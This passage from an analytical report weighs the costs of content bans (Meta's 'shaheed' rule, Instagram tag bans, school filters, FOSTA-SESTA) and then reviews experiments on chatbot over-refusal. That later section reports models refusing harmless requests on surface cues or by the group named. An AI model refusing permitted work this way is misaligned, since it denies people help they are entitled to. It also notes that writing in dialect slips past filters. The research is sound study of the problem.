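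SMEX (2024), a digital rights group in Beirut, welcomed the Board's advice, but CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change removed a safeguard and could let through content that promotes terrorism. It urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its rules against glorifying violence. The worry is reasonable because a post can glorify a killer without showing a weapon or naming an attack, and Meta then has to recognize the praise itself, which is harder than recognizing a word.

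The only result published so far is inconclusive. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, after the change. Daily posts containing "shaheed" that had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The new rule may well have caused some of this, but there was no comparison group, and the news changed too. For example, Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, which would have increased use of the word under any rule. The count also covers only popular posts and doesn't separate news reports from praise. To judge the trade-off, the Board would need to know how many of the additional posts Meta would have wanted to remove.

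Meta declined the Board's request to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for this policy in a form that would allow comparisons between languages. It said it would keep assessing accuracy but did not intend to collect and share that data.

### What people do when a tag disappears

In early 2012, journalists drew attention to online communities that promoted eating disorders, and Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr soon announced restrictions. Instagram stopped returning search results for some of the communities' hashtags and put warnings on others.

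In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues used 2.5 million Instagram posts to examine the aftermath of the restrictions. The title is one of the misspellings of "thigh gap" that users adopted to get around them. The misspellings became more complicated over time, and participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the groups that used them. Posts with the variant tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study.

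A second study, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), analyzed over two million posts and also found that variant spellings became more frequent over time. The two papers share authors and a platform, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation.

Georgia Tech also claims in its article's headline that banning words "makes it worse". The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the people who kept posting under misspelled tags were not a random sample. Suppose 100 people post under a tag, and 20 of them are severely ill. Instagram restricts the tag, 60 of the milder cases lose interest, and the rest move to a new spelling. The 20 severely ill people now make up half of the group, so the average post is much darker and the group is more committed, even though nobody has become sicker. A teenager who searched for the original tag out of curiosity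 and found nothing may be better off, but would not appear in the data.

The restrictions could still have made things worse. In the example, someone who follows the group to its new tag sees a higher proportion of posts from severely ill people than before, and less from people who are doing better. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare the restricted tags with similar ones that Instagram left alone. The studies do establish that the ban did not eliminate the community.

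Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing anyone who selects one links to organizations that can help. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Either change would keep the subject open to people looking for support, whom a tag ban blocks without offering help.

Evasion is the easiest response to study because misspelled tags are public. Other responses leave less of a trace. Brooke O'Dell, a student in Rockwood, told The Markup about using a phone to find blocked PDFs and emailing them to a school laptop. Jane Doe did not try to open sites that she knew Camdenton blocked. A log would record O'Dell's first attempt but would have no entry for the sites Doe avoided.

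### Deliberate choices and errors

Many parents and officials want a subject withheld and would not consider a filter faulty for blocking it. At a public meeting in Camdenton, all 13 residents who spoke supported the district. "If the parent allows this in the house, that's one thing," one parent said, but allowing it outside the family usurped the parents' authority. A school board member wanted to require parental consent before students could open sites "saying it's okay to be gay". Katy's school board unblocked its "human sexuality" category for high school students after a grievance, but refused to unblock The Trevor Project in elementary schools.

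Parents disagree about when and how a child should learn about sexuality, which is a serious argument for schools to leave the subject out. Families can still raise it at home, whereas parents who would rather wait lose that choice if the school teaches it. The same reasoning supports stricter chatbots for minors.

The argument for leaving the subject to families works less well for a child who can't safely ask at home and whose only other source may be the school's computer. The filters in Camdenton and Rockwood also didn't leave the subject to families, since students could still read one side of it at school. Forsyth County, Georgia, where schools have removed books from their libraries, does not filter LGBTQ sites as a category. Its technology chief, Mike Evans, said there would always be families on one side or the other, and that the district tries to stay away from that type of filtering.

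Showing an operator what it has blocked is a practical way to tell a deliberate choice from an error. Meta restored the hashtags when User Mag did this, and YouTube restored the videos that Wright named. Nobody had to persuade either company that the content was acceptable. With "shaheed", Meta already knew what it was removing, and changing the rule took four years of argument about whether the protection justified the removals.

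Camdenton falls between error and choice, because an error can become a choice once the operator knows about it and leaves it in place. After two letters from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the district unblocked only the four sites the letters named. The court treated the district's continued use of the filter after this warning as evidence of intent.

Accidental and deliberate bans call for different remedies. A more accurate classifier would have kept Instagram from hiding #gay. But if an operator means to hide a subject, better software only makes the ban more complete, and the burden can be reduced only by changing the rule.

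### Missing denominators

Most of these cases became public because someone affected had an audience, a lawyer or a reporter's attention. Oakley had millions of subscribers, and the ACLU took up Doe's case. The teenagers who posted about Instagram's search block had neither, and Meta acted only when a journalist called. *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) notes that organizations with medical information online usually don't know that filters are blocking them.

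The known cases are a skewed sample, probably in more than one way. LGBTQ people have national organizations that look for this kind of blocking, so their cases may be overrepresented compared with those of people recovering from addiction or survivors of war. Within any group, the people who most need privacy are the least likely to come forward.

Even a complete list of blocks would not show how heavily they burden a group, because it would omit the requests that went through and would not identify which blocked requests were benign. YouTube reported how many videos it had restored, but not how many LGBTQ videos it had or how many remained hidden. Meta has the posts it removed for containing "shaheed" and could have staff label a random sample in each language, much as it did when it tested the three signals. Outsiders can show that a block exists by searching Instagram or loading a website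 from a school laptop, but they can't see how many people encountered it.

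## Surveys and interviews with the people affected

A filter's log ends at the block page. To find out what people lost and what they did next, researchers have to ask them.

Oliver Haimson, Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Conservative, transgender and Black users reported more removals of posts and accounts than other users did. Conservatives' removed posts often broke the sites' rules, for example by spreading misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users often lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms had treated as adult content, and Black users often lost posts about racism. Groups with similar removal rates can therefore have very different rates of wrongful removal. The comparison relies on users' own accounts of what they posted, and people may remember a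 removal as more unfair than it was.

Much of the research on what happens after a removal concerns FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law meant to fight sex trafficking. Most of this research is about consenting sex workers, not trafficking victims. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains the legal difference. Sex trafficking means using force, fraud or coercion to make an adult sell sex, or causing anyone under 18 to do so by any means. Sex work by consenting adults includes legal work, such as webcam shows, and prostitution, which is illegal in the United States outside parts of Nevada. Some people have both done consensual sex work and been trafficked.

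### How liability became a topic ban

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act used to protect websites from civil suits and state prosecutions over what their users posted. FOSTA-SESTA removed part of that protection and created a new federal crime, which a website operator can commit even if no trafficking takes place. As Jones explains in *FOSTA* (2022), anyone who runs a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution can get up to 10 years in prison. The maximum is 25 years if the case involves the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregarded the site's contribution to sex trafficking.

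On paper, this is an intent-based rule, because guilt depends on what the operator meant to do. But operators can't easily tell which posts involve trafficking. Justice Department officials told GAO that online ads rarely, if ever, indicate that trafficking is taking place. Many ads don't mention sex and instead offer massage or "time and company". Like CIPA, the law penalizes operators only for blocking too little, so the safe choice is to drop the whole category.

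*440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (2024), a survey paper by Samantha Majic, Melissa Ditmore and a colleague, lists some of the changes many sites made in response to FOSTA. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, before the law took effect. Reddit banned four forums, including r/Escorts and r/SugarDaddy. Tumblr banned adult content in December, though the eight-month gap makes the law's role less certain. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) found that very few people had sued platforms for sex trafficking in the law's first two years, so the threat of liability changed the web much more than actual cases did.

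The seizure of Backpage also makes the effects of FOSTA-SESTA hard to isolate. Federal authorities seized the site, the largest for buying and selling sex, on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed the law. The law therefore could not have caused Backpage's closure, although Jones blames it. GAO concluded that nobody can trace the later changes in the market to one event or the other.

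This is a serious problem for judging the law. It matters less for learning what people do when a subject disappears from the sites they use, because both events had that effect.

### What sex workers lost

Hacking//Hustling's *Erased* (2020) reports on a survey, led by sex workers, of 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street in western Massachusetts. Backpage was shut down in April 2018, the same month FOSTA-SESTA became law, so the researchers asked what had changed since then rather than what the law had done.

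In the online group, 72.5% reported more economic instability and 81% had trouble advertising. Two-fifths had found more than half of their clients through Backpage, where ads were free, and 46% could not afford to advertise on sites that charged.

In the online group, 21% could no longer get harm-reduction resources they had once used online. Harm reduction means making an activity safer instead of trying to stop it. Sex workers used "bad-date lists" to warn one another about violent clients, and asked new clients for references from other sex workers. VerifyHim, a tool for checking clients, was among the resources that disappeared.

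These losses don't all count equally against the ban. Someone who considers prostitution exploitative may see fewer ads as a success, and most of the lost income came from a market that the law targets. The loss of a warning about a violent client is much harder to defend, even for someone who wants to end prostitution.

The street-based workers provide a rough comparison group. Most did not know what the law was, few had relied on the websites, and only 19% reported more economic instability. If a general downturn had caused the online group's problems, it should have hurt the street-based workers too. The two groups differ in many other ways, and none of the street-based workers called themselves financially secure to begin with. Still, the contrast makes it more likely that losing the websites caused the online group's problems.

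The evidence on violence is weaker than the report suggests. The report's text states that 33.8% of the online group reported an increase in violence from clients, but in its table 33.8% is the share who had experienced any violence since April 2018, compared with 36% who had experienced it before then. The yearly rate may well have risen, since the later period covers only two years and the earlier one covers all the time before that. The survey can't establish this because it didn't record how often the violence occurred or how long each person had been working.

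*SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, a summary from Senator Warren's office of a bill that would require federal research on the law's effects, cites a 2022 survey in which almost 40% of sex workers reported more physical and sexual assault after the law passed. The survey covered change over time, but it relied on respondents' memories of several years. According to the summary, no national investigation has examined how the law affected sex workers' health and safety.

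In a short article on the Hacking//Hustling survey, also titled *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) acknowledge that the online respondents all still had internet access and don't represent all sex workers. The online survey would have missed anyone who had lost that access. People who were angry about the law also had more reason to answer than those who had moved to another site without much trouble.

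Some people responded to the losses by organizing. Half of the online group said their involvement in the sex worker community had increased since the law passed. *Sex workers, online platforms, and deplatforming* (Majic and Ditmore, 2026) likewise found that losing accounts often led sex workers to share legal information and calls to action, despite the risks.

### Whether some groups lost more

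Fight for the Future (2025), a digital rights group, argues that the law did more harm to sex workers who are LGBTQ, disabled, poor, migrants or people of color. The national survey in *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* only partly supports this.

The researchers circulated a link through sex worker organizations in early 2023 and offered $20 for completing the questionnaire. They soon had 2,850 responses, many of them fraudulent. After discarding the suspicious ones and running a second round, they had 440 they trusted. Of these respondents, 78% had lost access to at least one platform, most often a social media site. Among those who had lost access and answered a question about income, about 84% said their income fell. (The paper's text gives 88%, but its table adds up to 84%.) Almost a third of the people whose income fell said it never recovered.

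The researchers found no significant relationship between losing access and race, gender or disability, though they had expected sex workers who were disabled, not white or not cisgender to lose access more often. After losing access, 69% of disabled respondents reported a drop in income, compared with 88% of those who were not disabled, perhaps because many disabled respondents had little income to lose.

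Feelings of safety did differ. The table shows the share of people who, after losing access to a platform, felt anxious about their online activity, felt watched or felt less safe.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 57% |
| Cisgender men | 43% |
| Transgender women | 47% |
| Other gender identities | 78% |
| White | 55% |
| Black | 49% |
| Other people of color | 74% |

The figure was high for people with other gender identities, a group made up largely of non-binary people and trans men, but Black respondents reported these feelings less often than white respondents, and trans women less often than cisgender women. The researchers tested many relationships, so some will look significant by chance. If the groups were really the same, differences at least as large as those by gender and race would each arise about one time in 40 to 70, so another survey should confirm them before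 anyone relies on them.

A press release, *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024), quotes Ditmore as saying that the team found greater losses of income and safety among sex workers who were non-white, gender-expansive or disabled. The researchers had predicted this, but their results contradict the prediction for income and only partly support it for safety.

Even if sex workers of every gender lose accounts at the same rate, transgender people may lose more accounts per person because they seem to be overrepresented among sex workers. About a quarter of the respondents were transgender or had another non-cisgender identity, far above these groups' share of American adults, but the figure isn't reliable because organizations recruited the sample through their own networks.

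The survey has a possible conflict of interest because its funder, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, had sued to overturn the law. But the researchers published several results that went against their own predictions, which is somewhat reassuring.

Jones's interviews suggest that the law could harm some sex workers more than others by making it harder for them to advertise, without affecting their chances of losing an account. Jones contacted 109 escorts and interviewed 34 transmasculine and non-binary escorts in eight countries. Many brought up the law unprompted. Free sites such as Craigslist and Backpage had let anyone advertise. In 2019, a basic ad in New York on one of the largest paid sites for female escorts cost $240 a month. Many paid sites had no category for trans men, and almost none had one for non-binary people.

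When the free sites closed, a cisgender woman could pay to advertise elsewhere, but a non-binary escort might have had no other place to advertise. A survey question about losing access to an account could easily miss this. London, a non-binary escort, could not find new clients and depended on a few regulars who knew London as a cisgender woman, which made it hard to start testosterone. Coen, an escort in Australia, lost clients when Backpage closed, even though prostitution was legal where Coen worked.

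Interviewees also described a trade-off between legal risk and physical safety. Jack, an American escort, could no longer discuss in advance what a client wanted. Others kept their messages vague or found new clients more reluctant to identify themselves. A ban on a subject could therefore make people less safe even if they can still work. But Jones interviewed no cisgender escorts, so the study can't show that transmasculine and non-binary escorts suffered more than cisgender ones. Jones presents the research as evidence for repealing the law.

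### What the law did for trafficking victims

Losses to consenting sex workers could be justified if the law prevented much trafficking. Its supporters had good reason to focus on websites, since according to GAO, traffickers found buyers mainly through the internet in 84% of the federal cases active in 2019 for which the method was known. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021) describes supporters' argument that the law would give police tools to go after the sites where traffickers sell people, including children.

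Prosecutors hardly used those tools in the law's first three years. GAO found at least 11 federal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled such sites. Only one, against the owner of cityxguide.com in June 2020, used the new law's aggravated provision. Prosecutors charged the basic offense in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant of it. By March 2021, no victim had received damages under the aggravated provision, and prosecutors had not sought restitution. Justice Department officials explained that the law was still new and that racketeering and money laundering charges had worked well.

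Investigations became harder because many sites moved their servers overseas, where requests for evidence can take months or years. Others required payment methods that were difficult to trace, and more buyers and sellers moved to social media and messaging apps. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators after the seizure of Backpage, which had generally answered legal requests for information.

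The FBI was describing the loss of Backpage, which authorities seized under older laws, although critics often cite this finding against FOSTA-SESTA. The law may have made the problem worse by giving other sites a reason to leave the country, or it may have made little difference once Backpage was gone.

Supporters can also reply that prosecutions are a poor measure of success. If sites close for fear of the law, there are fewer left to prosecute. Filter, a magazine that covers drug policy and sex work, reports that GAO also found the law could improve the chances of a conviction. And trafficking does such severe harm that even a small reduction could outweigh a lot of lost income.

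Nobody has shown a fall in trafficking that would make that argument convincing. GAO counted prosecutions, which depend on the government's effort as well as on the amount of trafficking. Closing a site also may not reduce the market for long. After Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage. When authorities seized Backpage, the buyers and sellers scattered across many sites.

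Trafficking survivors don't all agree about the law. The New Republic reports that sex workers and some survivors had warned that banning these websites would make people in the sex trade more vulnerable. But survivors also have a strong case for holding websites responsible for what they host. One survivor learned from an acquaintance that videos of their abuse were on Pornhub, which refused to take them down because the survivor hadn't posted them.

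### How trafficking survivors look for help

That account comes from Stephenson, Ramjit and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Technologies and Human Trafficking*. They interviewed 16 professionals who help survivors and five people who had been trafficked, three of whom now work with other survivors. They asked how traffickers use technology to control people and how survivors use it to get away.

Survivors contact support organizations through hotlines, text messages and social media. One young person disappeared while getting help, then used a computer at a public library to get back in touch through the organization's Facebook page. A filter that blocked social media on that computer would have prevented this, and one that blocked pages about trafficking or sexual abuse might have too.

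Many victims don't know that they are being trafficked, particularly when the trafficker is a partner or relative, so they don't use that word when they search for help. One interviewee gave the example of someone who googles what will happen "if your boyfriend takes your phone from you". A blocklist would probably allow this search because it contains no suspicious words. But if the same person added that the boyfriend was making them have sex for money, a filter could classify the search as prostitution and block it. Someone might now ask a chatbot instead, as some abuse survivors do. A topic-level ban would be more likely to block the person's question the more clearly they described their situation.

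Traffickers often read victims' messages, track their locations or demand to look through their phones. Survivors work around this by keeping a second phone or using code phrases with the people helping them. A victim may have just a few minutes on a safe device, so a block that would only annoy another user could make the victim miss a rare chance to reach someone.

The same survivors want platforms to remove more images of their abuse, which can stay online for years. The tools for removing them have large gaps. TakeItDown accepts requests only about images of people under 18, and StopNCII requires adults to have a copy of the image, which trafficking survivors often lack. Survivors need the images removed and the advice kept available, so a rule that removed all content about sexual exploitation, or none of it, would serve them badly.

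None of these studies measured how often a filter or a chatbot turned trafficking victims away. Stephenson and colleagues didn't ask about it directly, and five people were too few to estimate a rate. The surveys of sex workers can't provide one either. Eighteen of Hacking//Hustling's respondents said they had been trafficked by their own definition, which is too few to show how losing the websites affected victims. People still under a trafficker's control are also the least likely to answer a survey.

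A trafficking hotline could learn more by asking callers how they found the number and whether a website or chatbot had refused to help them first. It would still miss people who gave up after a refusal and never called.

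## Experiments on which requests chatbots refuse

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's refusals depend on who is asking by sending it versions of a request that differ only in that detail. A hotline caller can report a refusal, but cannot tell whether the chatbot would have answered someone else who asked the same thing. Researchers can also write harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the chatbot refuses.

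### How a model learns to refuse on surface cues

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model may then also refuse harmless requests that share phrases with the harmful ones. One of the paper's harmful requests begins "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" The word "fake" makes the request harmful, but training links the whole sentence to the refusal, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

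To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from the training requests but keep the rest of the wording. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then paraphrased each harmless version more and more loosely. The loosest paraphrase of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 refused these harmless requests before and after training.

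| | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about cues, because a model trained only on refusals refuses nearly everything. For the last column, training gave harmless requests with helpful answers four times the weight of harmful ones. That model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training examples, as the theory predicts. But it still refused 45% of the loosest paraphrases, so it had also become much more likely to refuse in general. In another run, the same model refused 96% of grade-school math problems after training. Adding harmless examples built from the triggers, instead of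 ordinary ones, cut this to 1%. Commercial developers train their models far more carefully, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

If a model's training includes many harmful requests about trafficking and few harmless ones, the model can learn to refuse requests because of their subject, which creates a topic-level ban that nobody wrote. Jigsaw's early classifiers learned to treat "gay" as toxic in much the same way.

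### Tests of over-refusal

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, in 2023. It pairs safe prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program. Llama 2 refused, saying it could not help anyone harm a living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench, released in 2024, contains many more harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

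*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran both tests on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most were small, and many were a few generations old. The table gives results for six of them on OR-Bench, which also includes some truly harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
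| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones was about zero (−0.03). Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, did badly on both, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. This bears on the last question from *Griggs*, whether another rule would serve the same purpose with a less unequal effect. Qwen's results suggest that a developer can often avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests. They don't show that any particular developer could make its model refuse less without getting more harmful answers, because differences in developers' skill and data could hide a trade-off that each of them faces.

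Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal habits stay stable within a model family. The Llama results in their table don't fit this well. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 11.1% to 3.7% to 0.3% over three releases, though the last model was also much larger. Their XSTest rates look too low. All of them are multiples of 1/450, which suggests they were calculated over all 450 XSTest prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. Llama-3-8B's reported 4.2% would be 7.6% of the safe prompts.

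### The large commercial models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models scored nearly perfectly on the classic over-refusal tests, which are mostly too easy for models from 2026.

Jordan also looked at what triggered the remaining refusals. Most of the refused requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused such a request and had the request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of them, the model answered the rewritten request on all four tries. A topic-level ban would have blocked the rewritten requests too, so these refusals depended on what the user asked for, not only on the subject.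 However, the sample excludes requests that a model always refused, and a topic ban would make a model refuse every time.

Biology is the clearest exception. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, including some written to be legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the legitimate prompts, more than double the 33.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 refused. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%. GPT-5.5 refused a slightly smaller share of the borderline prompts (51.9%) than of the legitimate ones, which is hard to explain if it was responding to risk.

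Developers have a much better reason for caution in biology than in most subjects, because a catastrophe is possible. But Gemini answered nearly all of these requests, which shows that a leading model can do so, though not whether Google accepted more risk in exchange. All of these models already have successors, and Anthropic has since narrowed its biology filters.

### When the user states an identity

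All of these tests varied the request. Others vary who is asking.

In an early test, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a short biography written by ChatGPT, followed by a request such as "How do people cheat on tests?" GPT-3.5 refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often when the biography described someone young, female or Asian American.

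GPT-3.5 tended to refuse political requests less often when they matched the user's views. It refused 44% of right-leaning requests from conservatives and 76% of the same requests from liberals. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. It also seemed to infer users' politics from other details, such as the football team they supported. Its pattern of refusals for fans of teams with conservative fan bases was more like its pattern for conservatives.

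The results for restricted information are less reliable than the political ones. Each identity had only five biographies, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, the refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly. The gap between women and men could therefore come partly from other details in the biographies. The political requests did not have this problem. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some biographies and not others, so the gaps on ordinary requests would be smaller. They warn that their biographies don't represent real members of any group.

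In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) made a much smaller change. They gave two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user first said that he was a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. Other versions had no introduction and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard English. Together, the models produced about 26,600 responses. Qwen never refused, and the table shows how often Gemma did.

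| | Identity stated | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or African American English | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White, or standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean, or Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity made a refusal 7.5 percentage points more likely than stating a White one. The gap nearly disappeared when prompts signaled identity only through dialect. They conclude that safety filters are too sensitive to explicit identity words, and that writing in dialect gets around them.

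The data better fit an explanation based on how the prompts were written. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 "refusals" were outright refusals, and 15 of those went to the user who said he was White, compared with 7 to the user who said he was Black. In nearly all the other cases, Gemma asked for more text or context, which is a natural response to half a sentence. The dialect versions also left out the user's introduction, including his job. Standard English prompts with no introduction had a "refusal" rate of 4.5%, so dropping the introduction is probably enough to explain most of the fall.

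The difference between Black and White users is harder to dismiss, because those two prompts differed by only one word. Haq and Saldías count a request for more text as a refusal because the user has to write again to get what another user got immediately. Writing again is a burden, but a much lighter one than getting no answer. Nothing suggests that a safety rule caused it.

*Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in refusals on a different task. The researchers asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, to classify the person in a picture as male or female, and varied the user's gender identity in the prompt. GPT-4V refused transgender and non-binary users significantly more often, even though the picture and the task were the same. The mention of a transgender user may have made the model more cautious about labeling anyone's gender, which would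 be a plausible reason to hesitate, but the refusals still give those users less access to the tool. Researchers who label images need this task far more often than people looking for help do.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the most realistic questions, 50 that people had posted on Counsel Chat, where therapists answer questions about mental health. The researchers sent each question to ChatGPT 5.3 as written, with a sentence saying that the user was straight, and with a sentence saying that the user was, for example, a lesbian or transgender. They sent each version three times, which produced 450 answers.

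ChatGPT never refused, but it mentioned the user's identity in response to 39 of the 50 questions from LGBTQIA+ users and 2 of the 50 from straight users. In nine cases, Callihoo and colleagues judged that it dwelt on the identity unnecessarily. A gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh got an explanation about gay men using humor as a social shield. The researchers classified two cases as discriminatory because the answers relied on stereotypes. In one, ChatGPT warned a man with depression from chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

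Some of the difference may be reasonable. Straight people rarely mention that they are straight, whereas someone who writes "I am a lesbian" before describing their loneliness may well think the two are connected. A therapist might notice this too but could ask about it, while ChatGPT sometimes made the connection itself.

In one case, ChatGPT came closer to withholding help. A lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter with severe depression and obsessive thinking, and in all three tries ChatGPT comforted the mother but offered practical strategies only if she asked again. When the same question mentioned no identity, it offered strategies without requiring a second request.

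The study found no refusals in 50 questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so it can't rule out a small gap. It also covered only depression, anxiety, self-esteem and breakups, and developers have more reason to train chatbots to refuse questions about subjects like sex or drugs. Still, stating an LGBTQIA+ identity in an ordinary mental health question seems much more likely to change ChatGPT's answer than to make it refuse.

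### When the request is about a group

Whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend on which group the request is about, even when it doesn't depend on who is asking. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with hostile requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for an essay on why members of some group shouldn't have important jobs in technology, and inserted each of 41 groups into every template. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

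On average, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish, and least often for Americans, Canadians, the French, men, women and Taoists. In one example, a model would not produce stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. The pattern was not universal, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. For targets that combined a group that drew many refusals with one that drew few, such as Mexican men, refusal rates were usually closer to those for the first group.

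The requests in this test were hostile, so a high refusal rate means the chatbot protected the people they targeted. In a test like XSTest, the same rate would mean the chatbot was turning away people with harmless questions. Readers therefore can't judge a chatbot's fairness from how often it refuses prompts about transgender people unless they know what the prompts asked for.

Khorramrouz and Levy consider the uneven protection a bias, and want models to judge a request by its content and intent instead of the group it names. One could reply that an essay against hiring Mexicans does more damage than one against hiring Canadians, because more employers are already inclined to believe it. A chatbot following a harm-based rule might then refuse the first more readily. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how severely each group would be harmed, so their results can't show whether the gaps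 are too large.

Experiments that test only hostile requests can't show why the models refused. Researchers also need to test harmless requests about the same groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hostile requests about one group and 60% about another. If it refuses 2% of harmless requests about each group, it is better at recognizing hatred of the first. If it instead refuses 30% of harmless requests about the first group, it may just be reacting to the group's name.

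Al Hasan and Biswas tested both kinds on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, some hateful and some harmless. Because some groups appear more often in the hateful part, they calculated each group's refusal rate separately for hateful and harmless prompts and combined the two rates in the same proportions for every group. This changed some rates by one or two percentage points.

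Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. The related model Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a response might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B's higher refusal rate for harmless prompts about Jewish people didn't come with better protection against hateful ones. It responded harmfully to 0.19% of the hateful prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.05% of those about LGBTQ people, though both rates are tiny.

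People mention their own religion, ethnicity or sexuality more often than others do, so refusing requests that mention these topics can burden a group even if the refusals don't depend on who is asking. Tests that change only the user's biography won't detect this effect.

In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) found that language that takes heterosexuality for granted could also set off models' safety mechanisms, while LGBTQ+ slang drew responses with more negative emotion. Slang users had more trouble with the tone of the answers than with refusals.

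With images, the gap in refusal rates between groups depends heavily on the model. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about people of different ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models never exceeded 2.2% for any group, so their gaps were at most 2.2 percentage points. Qwen-3-VL in Haq and Saldías's test and ChatGPT in Callihoo and colleagues' never refused, so they had no gap.

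### What counts as a refusal

The studies define refusals differently, and the definition can change the result. Counting only outright refusals would have reversed the gap between Black and White users in Haq and Saldías's test. *RefusalBench* reports an overall refusal rate of 30.2%, or 47.3% if partial answers also count as refusals.

Most of the large studies use software to classify chatbots' answers, and these automated judges are fairly good at spotting a plain refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different companies, whose estimates across the models had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. Khorramrouz and Levy's judges scored 98 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for full refusals, but only about 55 at telling full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. Comparisons of how often chatbots refuse are therefore more trustworthy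 than comparisons of how much help they give. Callihoo and colleagues had people read every answer, and so noticed changes that a count of refusals would have missed.

Human error can also affect the data. In one case, a woman asked ChatGPT about hearing voices without mentioning her sexuality, and the recorded answer discussed her being bisexual. ChatGPT may have made this up, but the researchers copied the answers into a spreadsheet by hand, so someone may have pasted the wrong one.

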